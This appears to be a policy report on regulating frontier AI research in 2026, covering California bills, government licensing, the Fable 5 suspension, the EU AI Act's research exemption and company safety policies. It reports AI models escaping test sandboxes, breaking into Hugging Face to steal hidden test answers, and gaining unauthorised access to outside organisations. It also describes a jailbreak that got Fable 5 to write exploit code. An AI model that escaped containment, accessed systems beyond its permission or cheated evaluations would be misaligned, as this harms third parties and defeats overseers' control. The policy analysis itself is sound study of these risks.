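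A company can check whether an experiment would exceed a cap on computing before starting it, and the encryption cases suggest that a cap would also be easier to defend in court. But computing is only a rough measure of danger, so a cap might prevent a useful experiment while leaving enough computing for a dangerous one. Companies might also cut safety research first to stay under the cap, which is presumably why SB 27 would let the state set a minimum for it.

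The cap looks like the better way to slow research over the next year or two, provided that California closes the loophole for small models and sets an effective percentage. A ban on capabilities would fit better with the licensing schemes that some of these bills also propose, because an agency could then test each model before deciding whether to license it.

Microsoft called for graduated safeguards on autonomous AI research, including recursive self-improvement, in a December 2026 white paper, according to Newsweek. The company also wants legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities and government evaluation of advanced models. Graduated rules would answer part of Schlangen's objection, because a company could face light duties for a coding agent and much heavier ones for a system that ran a whole research programme. Lawmakers would still have to define each step, but a mistake at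 the lower levels would mean some extra paperwork for a company rather than prison for its staff.

Lorica is more favourable to a rule that companies must evaluate internal models before using them to build successors, which is close to what AB 1 requires. He asks who would set the criteria, and doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough. He is less convinced by proposals for three to nine months of public use before a model could do internal research, because the public would not give the model access to a laboratory's training systems. This objection also applies to SB 27 if its waiting period is meant for learning about a model's risks. But Lifland and colleagues value the period mainly because it would gain time, and a delay can do that even if nobody learns anything from customers.

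### Support and prospects

Some people at the affected companies support the California bills. Mowshowitz names Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao of OpenAI, who welcome the bills, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who hopes Google will back them. All three were expressing personal views. Mowshowitz also rejects the charge that the bills would favour the largest companies, because the main restrictions would apply only to those companies.

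Mowshowitz would not have endorsed SB 27 a year earlier, because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks waiting is riskier, because recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. His case for accepting an imperfect law depends heavily on that forecast, since legislators have time to fix the definitions and loopholes first if self-improvement takes much longer. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project also thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, though he stresses the uncertainty.

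California's legislature, which begins its main work on 4 January 2027, will consider a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney to pause the development of self-improving AI. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes such a moratorium as part of a package that includes emergency shutdown plans. Governor Gavin Newsom and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, both support new AI rules in general, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026).

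SB 27's April start would be very fast for a legislature, and Lifland and colleagues worry that even April may be too late. Congress might also prevent the bill from taking effect. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would override for three years any state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

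## Licensing the most advanced models

Some of the 2026 bills would require companies to get an agency's approval before they build or release a frontier model. Such a licence could apply to the developer, the training run, the finished model or its release, and these options affect research to very different degrees.

| What needs a licence | When the authority decides | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|
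| The developer | Before the company does any frontier work | Covers all of it, but only through general conditions such as good security |
| The training run | Before a large run starts | Can stop large experiments, but leaves small ones alone |
| The finished model | After training, before anyone uses the model | Keeps the model out of the company's own research until approval |
| The release | Before outsiders get the model | None directly |

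In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) explains how several licences could work together. Microsoft would need one for a data centre, and OpenAI would need a second to train a model there and a third to offer it to customers. Smith, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, wants licensing to cover training because a rival country could steal a model from a badly protected data centre before its release.

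Before a training run, the authority can check the building's security and the company's plans for testing, but it can only guess at what the model will be able to do. Smith would therefore require regular tests during the run.

A release licence can influence training indirectly if the authority refuses to approve models whose developers trained them carelessly. But this has no effect on a company that does not plan to release its model.

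Licensing a finished model is also different from licensing its release. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model to the general public as Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and to a small group of partners working on cyber defence as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. A regulator would have made one decision if it licensed the finished model and two if it licensed each release.

### The proposals of 2023

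Licensing became a popular idea in 2023, partly because AI companies asked for it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate he wanted an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (Tom Wheeler, *Licensing AI is not the answer*, Brookings, 2024). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon said something similar.

Guha and colleagues describe several other licensing proposals. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license companies to deploy advanced general-purpose models if the companies tested the models first, reported accidents and accepted audits. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham wanted to require an operating licence for platforms above a threshold based on users and sales. That threshold would have missed OpenAI before ChatGPT, when few people had heard of the company. Some organisations also wanted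 licences for individual engineers.

Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere compared licensing wide deployment to approving drugs. They also considered licensing development, because somebody might steal or leak a dangerous model, or the developer might not intend to deploy it widely. Anthropic compared its safety policy to testing cars and aircraft before they are sold.

Comparisons with drugs, aircraft and cars are useful, but they support licensing AI models less than they seem to. American drug companies need permission to test a new drug on people, and aircraft makers need it for experimental flights, so both systems cover some work before sale. But these regulators know what the product is for, which helps them design realistic tests, such as crash tests that imitate common road accidents. This is harder for a general-purpose model because it has no single use to imitate.

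Drug approval is also slow. Guha and colleagues report a median review time of 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, and of about ten months for standard applications in 2018. By comparison, Anthropic took less than four months to go from first using Mythos Preview internally to releasing Mythos 5.

### The executive order on early access

Congress passed none of these proposals. The President set up the first American system resembling a licence for frontier models, after Anthropic announced in April 2026 how good Mythos Preview was at hacking.

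Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, set up a voluntary scheme. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials would design a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA, which once reviewed cryptography papers, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could ask whether a model still under development qualified. If it did, they could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose.

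The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. It also does not limit what a developer does with a model in-house. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme does not cover developers who decline to take part, and that the order provided no new funding.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

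Ten days later, on 12 June, the government stopped the distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had released three days earlier. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that a letter from the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could have access to either model, including foreigners who worked for Anthropic in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

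The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do things its safeguards should block. Researchers at Amazon had found a prompt that made Fable 5 identify flaws in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said this amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's account that the flaws were minor and the government already knew about them.

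In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and said it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks, and all of them could produce the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic has a stake in these results, but the tests are specific enough for others to repeat.

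On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule on Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted harmless programming more often.

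The government's complaint was about a public product, but the letter also affected research. Rozenshtein points out that export rules could keep foreign researchers from a model they were needed to fix, and that lasting rules of this kind would make it hard for American companies to hire from abroad. A nationality rule is a strange way to control AI research because it stops only foreign researchers and lets everyone else continue.

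The legal basis was also doubtful. The Commerce Department had long held that using software over the internet is not an export, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a considerable stretch to treat a chatbot's answers as a release of the technology behind it. An Anthropic customer sued, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

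OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead, at the government's request, it began with a "limited preview for a small group of trusted partners" and told officials who the partners were. The administration approved customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. On 8 July, the administration let OpenAI launch the model broadly.

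OpenAI agreed to this voluntarily, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls implicitly threatened every later model. Its author, Adam Conner, thinks the administration's steps together created a licensing system, though no single one did. The think tank criticizes the administration, but people with different politics reached the same view. When Trump signed the order, a writer at a right-leaning technology think tank predicted that it would become an involuntary approval system. The writer later claimed vindication in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

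The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, an article in the national security law publication Lawfare, that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether a participating company may share its models with other governments. In early November, the technology news site The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

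There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret. A published hacking test could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it or to score just below the threshold. Neither risk explains why the deadlines, the grounds for refusal and the way to appeal should also be secret.

### Power without a procedure

The events of June show that the American government can stop a release very quickly. The government needed no inspectors and no new law, because Anthropic ran both models on servers it controlled and obeyed the letter within hours. Stopping a release like this is much easier than finding a secret experiment on eight chips, but it would have been much harder if Anthropic had published the weights.

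They also show how badly a government can make such a decision without a procedure. The encryption rules of the 1990s at least gave officials a nominal deadline, whereas Anthropic received no deadline, no published standard and little explanation. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of proportionate remedies, which left officials with emergency controls and private pressure.

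Such discretion also makes it hard to tell whether a decision was made for safety or out of a grudge. The Pentagon had been in a dispute with Anthropic for months and had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk". The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the action. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the motive was punishment more than fear of the model. That is speculation, and Conner concedes that another administration might legitimately have done the same. If the government had published its criteria, outsiders could have checked whether the decision followed them.

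Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law. In September, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill along these lines. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block certain models and let their developers challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

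Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further by requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model. Under the Senate draft, a company could presumably proceed if the government did not respond, but under Schiff's bill it would have to wait. According to Transformer's December survey of AI bills, Schiff's bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations, and would not override stronger state laws.

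A statute that set deadlines and required written reasons would deal with the worst of the secrecy. But the MONITOR Act would place the regulator in the department that sent the June letter, so a lot would depend on how well Congress protected the regulator from political pressure.

### Whether governments can enforce a licence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against licensing in 2023, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that malicious developers would train without a licence, and that falling training costs would defeat any attempt to catch them by watching data centres. They cited image recognition, where the cost of training a system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. At the rates of progress Barnett cites for language models, the computing needed would take between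 11 months and three and a half years to fall that much.

They concluded that licensing would provide a delay of a few years at most. Many supporters would be happy with that. Companies can use the time to repair software that a new model could attack, as Anthropic's partners were doing with Mythos 5. Licences for the newest models would also be needed only by the few companies that can build them, and that list changes slowly.

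The June episode supports both sides. The government easily found the developer and got it to comply. But if Anthropic's tests are right, people could have obtained the same exploit from Kimi K2.7, whose developer is in China and had no reason to ask Washington for permission. An American licence can delay a new ability only until a company outside the US has it too.

Guha and colleagues expect similar evasion. Export controls on software were so hard to enforce that governments controlled hardware instead, and chip companies then altered their products to stay within the rules. They also warn that small models keep catching up with large ones, so the number of models that need a licence could grow until it overwhelmed the agency. Raising the threshold as the frontier moves would keep the number down, but older models that are still dangerous would no longer need approval.

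### Whether licences protect the largest companies

Wheeler's objection draws on his experience running the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017. The agency oversees more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. Broadcasters originally had to meet conditions meant to promote competition and a diversity of voices. Over time the industry got many of these weakened or removed, and the licences came to protect the businesses that held them.

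The cost of approval can also keep out newcomers. Guha and colleagues cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $985 million. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if thousands of applications depend on a few approved models, one security flaw affects all of them.

A high threshold would resolve most of this. A company that spends a billion dollars a year on research can afford to have its models tested, and a start-up below the threshold wouldn't need a licence. But Wheeler also objects to high thresholds, because they leave out the smaller open models that anyone can download and modify. He compares these to pirate radio, and recalls shutting down a station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. It is difficult to satisfy both objections, because requiring small developers to get a licence burdens them, while exempting them leaves their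 models unlicensed.

Wheeler would prefer a federal agency that enforces standards on the effects of all AI products. His example is a talking toy, Tickle Me Elmo, which had to meet a limit on radio interference however its makers designed it. This approach would work for many ordinary harms, such as fraud, but less well for a model that might help somebody attack a power grid, because the first violation could be a disaster. It is also similar to licensing, since the toy needed a certificate before it could go on sale.

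The June 2026 letter harmed competition in a way these critics had not emphasised, by restricting one leading company while its largest rivals kept selling comparable models. Government control over early access could also favour some customers. Conner imagines officials giving one political party a new model before an election and withholding it from the other. Published rules that apply equally to everyone would reduce both dangers, and Anthropic has asked for them.

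Narayanan and Kapoor saw the companies' lobbying for licences as regulatory capture. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the June order and its follow-up, so the industry had influence, but that influence didn't protect Anthropic from the export controls. The greater risk of capture may come from technical standards, because officials often need the companies' help to write them. An industry-funded regulator would face that risk even more directly.

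### Whether an agency could judge a model

Guha and colleagues doubt that anyone can set a general standard for a technology with so many uses. An agency could instead test for a few specific dangers, as the June order does with hacking. This is more manageable, but it can still be hard. In the Fable 5 dispute, the two sides argued about one technique and a handful of software flaws, and they could not agree on whether it was an emergency.

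Anthropic says nobody in the industry has an agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which would score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

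The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first, if weaker models really could do the same. A government might reasonably want its own measure, since the models' developers would be writing this one.

Updates also make licensing difficult. Companies change their models often, and a change can fix one problem while creating another, so an agency has to decide when a company must apply again. If Anthropic had needed fresh approval for its new filter, the repair would have taken longer. American drug regulators have experimented with approving a plan for future changes along with a medical device, and something similar might work for AI safeguards.

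An agency needs experts, and most of them work in industry. The Commerce Department already has some at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, and Smith suggests the Energy Department's laboratories as another source. The government resolved the Fable 5 case in 18 days and the GPT-5.6 case in 12. This suggests it can handle a few models a year without the delays of drug approval, although the quality of the reviews is impossible to judge.

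### Why a release licence misses internal deployment

A company needs a release licence only to give outsiders access to a model. Before then, its staff can use the model to write code, run experiments and design its successor without permission. Most of Mythos Preview's severe incidents involved internal versions, so a release licence could not have prevented them.

The MONITOR Act's approval rule would delay a new model's sale but let the company use it for research immediately. SB 27's waiting period would do almost the opposite, delaying the model's use in research but not its sale. The MONITOR Act's rule makes more sense for anyone worried mainly about hackers, but it doesn't cover research, which is the most important use for anyone worried about recursive self-improvement.

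A slow release licence could widen the gap between what companies have and what outsiders know about. If approval took six months, a company could spend that time using the model to build the next one, while the public saw only the older product. Companies lose revenue while they wait, which gives them a reason to seek approval early, but that reason is weaker if the model is more valuable for research than as a product.

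Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a partial remedy two days before the June letter. He called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and included automated research among the dangers to test for, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. But in the passage Rozenshtein quotes, he wanted the government to have the power to "block or deter deployment". If deployment means only release to customers, a company could keep using a model in its own laboratory after it failed the test.

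To close this gap, a law would have to require approval before a company's own staff could use a model in their work. This is hard because an agency can't test a model that nobody has run, and testing a frontier model is itself research. A workable rule might let a small team evaluate the model in isolation, but require a licence before the company connects the model to its main code, its training systems or the internet. Officials would then have to verify what happens on a private network, which is much harder than noticing that a product has gone on sale.

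## The research exemption in the European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, is the largest AI law so far. Like a release licence, it mostly applies once a system reaches customers or goes into use. But European officials think some duties for the most powerful models begin before training. That view is hard to reconcile with the Act's exemption for research and testing, and two accidents at AI companies in the summer of 2026 led to a dispute over the problem.

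### What the Act exempts

Article 2 of the EU AI Act has two paragraphs on research. Article 2(6) exempts any AI system or model that its developer built, and put into service, only for scientific research and development. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of a model that Google DeepMind helped build to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies. This exemption has no time limit, but a system loses it if it acquires any other purpose.

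Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI system or model before it goes on the market or into service. The exemption applies whatever the activity's purpose, so companies can use it for commercial products. For example, a company could build a tool for screening job applicants and test it on invented applications without meeting the Act's requirements, but it would have to meet them once an employer started using the tool.

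Article 2(8) ends with an exception: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." If the company tested its tool on people applying for real jobs, the Act would apply. The developer of a high-risk system such as this one needs a testing plan that describes the trial's methods, place, duration and participants, according to Springlex's *Article 60 Testing of high-risk AI systems in real world conditions*.

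What counts as real-world testing is unclear. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article about medical AI, suggests that purely technical checks may still count as development. It also describes ways a developer might try to avoid the rules, such as running the system abroad or feeding live data into a simulation.

The lawmakers gave their reasons for the exemption in Recital 25, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the EU AI Act. They wanted to support innovation, respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research. Researchers must still obey other European laws, including those on data protection. The EU amended the Act on 8 July 2026, shortly before the accidents became public, but did not change Article 2(8) (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

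### Scientific research and product research

The Act doesn't define scientific research, although Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looks for a definition in the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. Under that law, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. Product research includes scaling up a manufacturing process or looking for new uses for a substance.

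Pistillo takes two criteria from this, scale and purpose. Training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study how the flaw behaves would count as scientific research, while finding a way to use a company's chips more efficiently would count as product research.

Both criteria have problems, as Pistillo acknowledges. Some pure science is done on a very large scale. The paper in which one team at the Large Hadron Collider announced the Higgs boson had about 3,000 authors. Purpose is hard to judge when a general discovery can end up in a product, as the mHC method did at DeepSeek.

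The distinction matters a lot for companies that use AI to do AI research. Under Recital 25, a system used for research remains subject to the Act unless it was built solely for scientific research. A company therefore can't exempt a general coding agent just by giving it research to do. A model built only to design better models is a harder case, but on Pistillo's reading, its work would probably count as product research if the results went into the company's next model.

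### When the duties on large models begin

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk" (roughly, a risk of serious, large-scale harm). The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. DeepSeek-V3 was below the threshold.

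The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tie the start of these duties mainly to the large pre-training run, which gives a model its general abilities.

| Stage | What the Commission expects |
|---|---|
| Small experiments before the main run | No systemic-risk duties yet |
| Planning the main run | An estimate of the total computing, and a notice to the Commission within two weeks if it will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP |
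| From the start of the run | Continuous work to assess and reduce systemic risks |
| After release | The same work, for as long as the model remains in use |

The Act barely regulates research on methods. Developers don't have to count the computing they use for exploratory projects that lead to more efficient training. An experiment like the one behind mHC could therefore reduce the computing needed to train every later model without bringing any model closer to the threshold.

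The notice gives officials some warning of a large training run, which most AI laws don't do. But a company can start the run without the Commission's approval.

A voluntary code of practice goes into more detail. Most leading Western AI companies signed it, though Meta did not, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). In the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the signatories accept that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including "during development that occurs before and after" it reaches the market. They also commit to deciding whether to continue developing a model based on whether its risks are acceptable, according to the AI Act Explorer. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The code is a temporary measure until European standards are ready.

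The Act doesn't apply to development, yet companies have legal duties under it during development. These duties probably follow from the decision to sell. A company that wants to offer a large model in Europe has to be able to show that it managed the risks from the start of training. A company that never plans to sell the model there can argue that it has no such duties.

### Models that stay inside the company

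Pistillo thinks the Act also covers many models that a company only uses itself. The argument has three steps:

- The Act applies when a developer puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it for the developer's "own use in the Union".
- For general-purpose models, the Act mentions only placing them on the market. But under Recital 97, a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service.
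- A model needs tools and permissions to do useful work inside a company, so in practice the company nearly always builds it into a system first.

This reading would close much of the gap that a release licence leaves, but an American company could try to avoid the Act by keeping a new model away from its European staff. The Act might still apply if those staff used the model's output. The European Commission also takes a narrower view of internal use. Its guidelines treat a model used internally as being on the market if the company needs it to provide a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A company could argue that a model used only to design its successor, which is the use that most worries supporters of SB 27, does neither.

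### The break-ins of summer 2026

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July. Two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to get out of a secure test environment and onto the internet. The Next Web reported that the models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test by stealing the hidden answers.

Anthropic had a similar accident. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations.

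On 2 August, a year after the rules on general-purpose models took effect, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them. It can now demand information, test models, order a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office some documents voluntarily, but officials found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this on 14 October. In a speech that day, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the AI Office had asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether companies run models in environments they can't break out of, according to Constantin. On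 9 October, Virkkunen had told the European Commission's scientific panel that the first requests went to the makers of the world's most advanced models. The Commission had called that meeting to discuss loss of control and recursive self-improvement.

The next step may be a formal investigation of both companies. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December that proceedings could open that month or slip to January. The Commission would confirm only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. It had also wanted to know whether the break-ins affected any organisation based in the EU.

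### Whether the exemption covers the break-ins

Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply because both accidents happened during testing, which Article 2(8) exempts. Their argument has good support in the text. The exemption covers "any" testing before launch, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. Much of the language about a model's whole life cycle comes from recitals, guidelines and a voluntary code, none of which can override an article of the Act. The guidelines themselves state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

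The exception for real-world testing probably doesn't defeat this argument. The agents did attack real computers, but the rules for such tests are written for trials that a developer plans to run outside the laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to keep their tests inside it.

People familiar with the Commission's plans gave Bloomberg another reading, in which the accidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The breach would then be the company's poor preparation, and the escape would be evidence of it. Article 55, which sets out the duties for models with systemic risk, supports this reading because it covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. The article also requires companies to evaluate their models, and it would be odd if the Act required them to run these tests but not to run them safely.

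The exemption covers only testing before launch, so much may depend on whether the models were already on sale in Europe. The European Commission treats later versions of a model as the same model if the same company develops them. If OpenAI had already released Sol in Europe when the test took place, the exemption would be a weak defence for that model. It would be much stronger for an experimental model that OpenAI never released.

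Timing could also limit the penalties. OpenAI's break-in became public before the Commission could fine anyone, so it may be easier to penalise a company for poor containment that continued after 2 August than for the break-in itself. The Commission could try to treat a failure to report the incident as a separate breach. Its guidelines list cyberattacks among the serious incidents companies must report, but the wording seems to be aimed more at attacks on a model than at attacks by one.

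The Commission's reading seems more convincing when applied to companies that sell large models in Europe, because otherwise the duty to manage risks during development would have very little effect. It is less convincing for a model that never leaves the laboratory. If lawmakers want to cover those models, they should probably change Article 2(8) instead of relying on officials to interpret it.

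### What a narrower exemption would cost

Removing Article 2(8) altogether would be expensive for universities. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check their data, write technical documentation and run a quality management system. A company can spread that cost over the sales of a product. A doctoral student who builds ten versions of a diagnostic tool and discards nine might need paperwork for all ten, and would have no sales to cover the cost.

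*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that in many cases the Act's research exemptions don't fit the way people do AI research. Researchers often release their models so that others can check the results, but Pistillo cites legal scholars who think a public release probably ends the exemption for purely scientific systems. The Act also exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk.

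A narrower change, applying only above a compute threshold, could spare most universities. At the speed assumed earlier for experiments under the draft treaty, eight H100 chips would take about five months to reach 10²³ FLOP, the Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model, and about 40 years to reach 10²⁵. The Commission raised the lower threshold to 10²³ after an earlier draft, partly because academics and non-profit groups had developed several models below that level. A duty to contain tests of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, whether or not the developer plans to sell them, would therefore affect very few universities or small companies as developers.

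But universities also experiment on models that other people trained. Anyone with enough chips to run DeepSeek-V4 can download it and let it act as an agent, and a careless test could go wrong at a university as well as at OpenAI. If the duty applied to everyone who tests a large model, it would especially burden safety researchers, who often provoke bad behaviour on purpose. If it applied only to the original developer, small laboratories would avoid that burden, but the duty would not cover their careless tests.

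A compromise modelled on the chemicals law would let researchers keep the exemption as long as they work under controlled conditions. Many academic experiments could meet this condition at little cost by using a computer with no internet connection. Experiments on agents that browse the web would be harder, since a small laboratory might have to build an imitation of the internet or give up the project. The rule would also have to list the required precautions in advance, because OpenAI thought its test environment was secure, and a university could hardly promise that no model would find a flaw its staff didn't know about.

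## AI companies regulating themselves

A company can restrict its own research without most of the difficulties a government faces. It can see what its staff and computers are doing. The First Amendment limits only the government, so it doesn't stop a company from telling employees what to work on or what to publish. But it is doubtful whether a company will keep a promise to restrict its research once doing so becomes expensive, especially if its rivals have made no such promise.

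### Safety policies and their thresholds

Most leading developers have a safety policy, which lists dangerous abilities and the precautions the company will take once a model has them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The policies use capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do rather than how much computing power it took to train.

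The thresholds for biological weapons and hacking mostly trigger precautions against outsiders misusing or stealing the model. By 2025 all three companies also had thresholds for automated AI research, where the danger could arise inside the company.

| Policy | Threshold for automated research | What the company promised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | A model could fully automate the work of a junior researcher who works remotely | Better protection against theft, and a written case that the risk from a model pursuing its own goals is acceptable |
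| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Better protection against theft |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | A model is a superhuman research scientist, or AI progress runs at five times its 2024 speed for several months | A halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost | Better protection against theft, and a safety review before large-scale internal use |

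Nearly all these promises let the research continue under better protection. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is the exception, but it could take effect very late. One trigger is a lasting increase in the pace of progress, such as a generation of progress in four weeks. If OpenAI waited three months to confirm that the pace would last, about three generations would already have passed. The other trigger, a superhuman research scientist, might come sooner, but OpenAI would have to decide for itself when a model had reached that level.

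Companies can also rewrite their policies. Anthropic originally committed to pausing training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to do this unilaterally, arguing that a pause would do little good if less careful competitors carried on. OpenAI's 2025 policy lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without them, provided it announces the change first. Both positions are reasonable for a single company, but they weaken the promises most when competition is intense.

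California's SB 53 gives the policies some legal force. A large developer must follow the safety plan it publishes, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The company can change the plan if it publishes the new version within 30 days and explains why. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California carries out the law to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

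### What followed the calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

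He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Other company heads soon joined the call (Gibson 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, and on 23 September Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down.

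Anthropic took the first step on its own by giving outside evaluators access to the company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, describes the access as permanent. The evaluators had started work by the time of Amodei's second essay, on 30 November. They are meant to examine how Anthropic trains its models as well as the finished products, so the promise covers research. But they only check and report, and Anthropic still decides what to do about their findings.

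Amodei announced two further measures that November. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect model weights better and improve its alignment work. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models."

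The 14-day wait is the most direct limit on research that any of these companies has announced, but it is short. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants the race towards superintelligence to stop, was nearly speechless at how little Anthropic had offered. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once full self-improvement begins. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and six of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. These totals probably overstate the delay, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

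The two-week wait might be more useful for finding problems than for gaining time, since Mythos Preview's worst problems appeared only during internal use. Under the new promise, staff could use a model for other work for two weeks before it helped design its successor. Much depends on how Anthropic applies the definition, since the company itself decides which models advance the frontier and which projects are aimed at capabilities.

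The six-week delay is harder to assess. Amodei calls it very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But it postponed one training run, and researchers could keep testing new methods in the meantime. Investors did not seem to mind. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares, which had been on sale for less than two weeks, rose about 8% on the news, though one morning's trading is little evidence of how investors would react to a year-long delay.

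### From a federal plan to a private one

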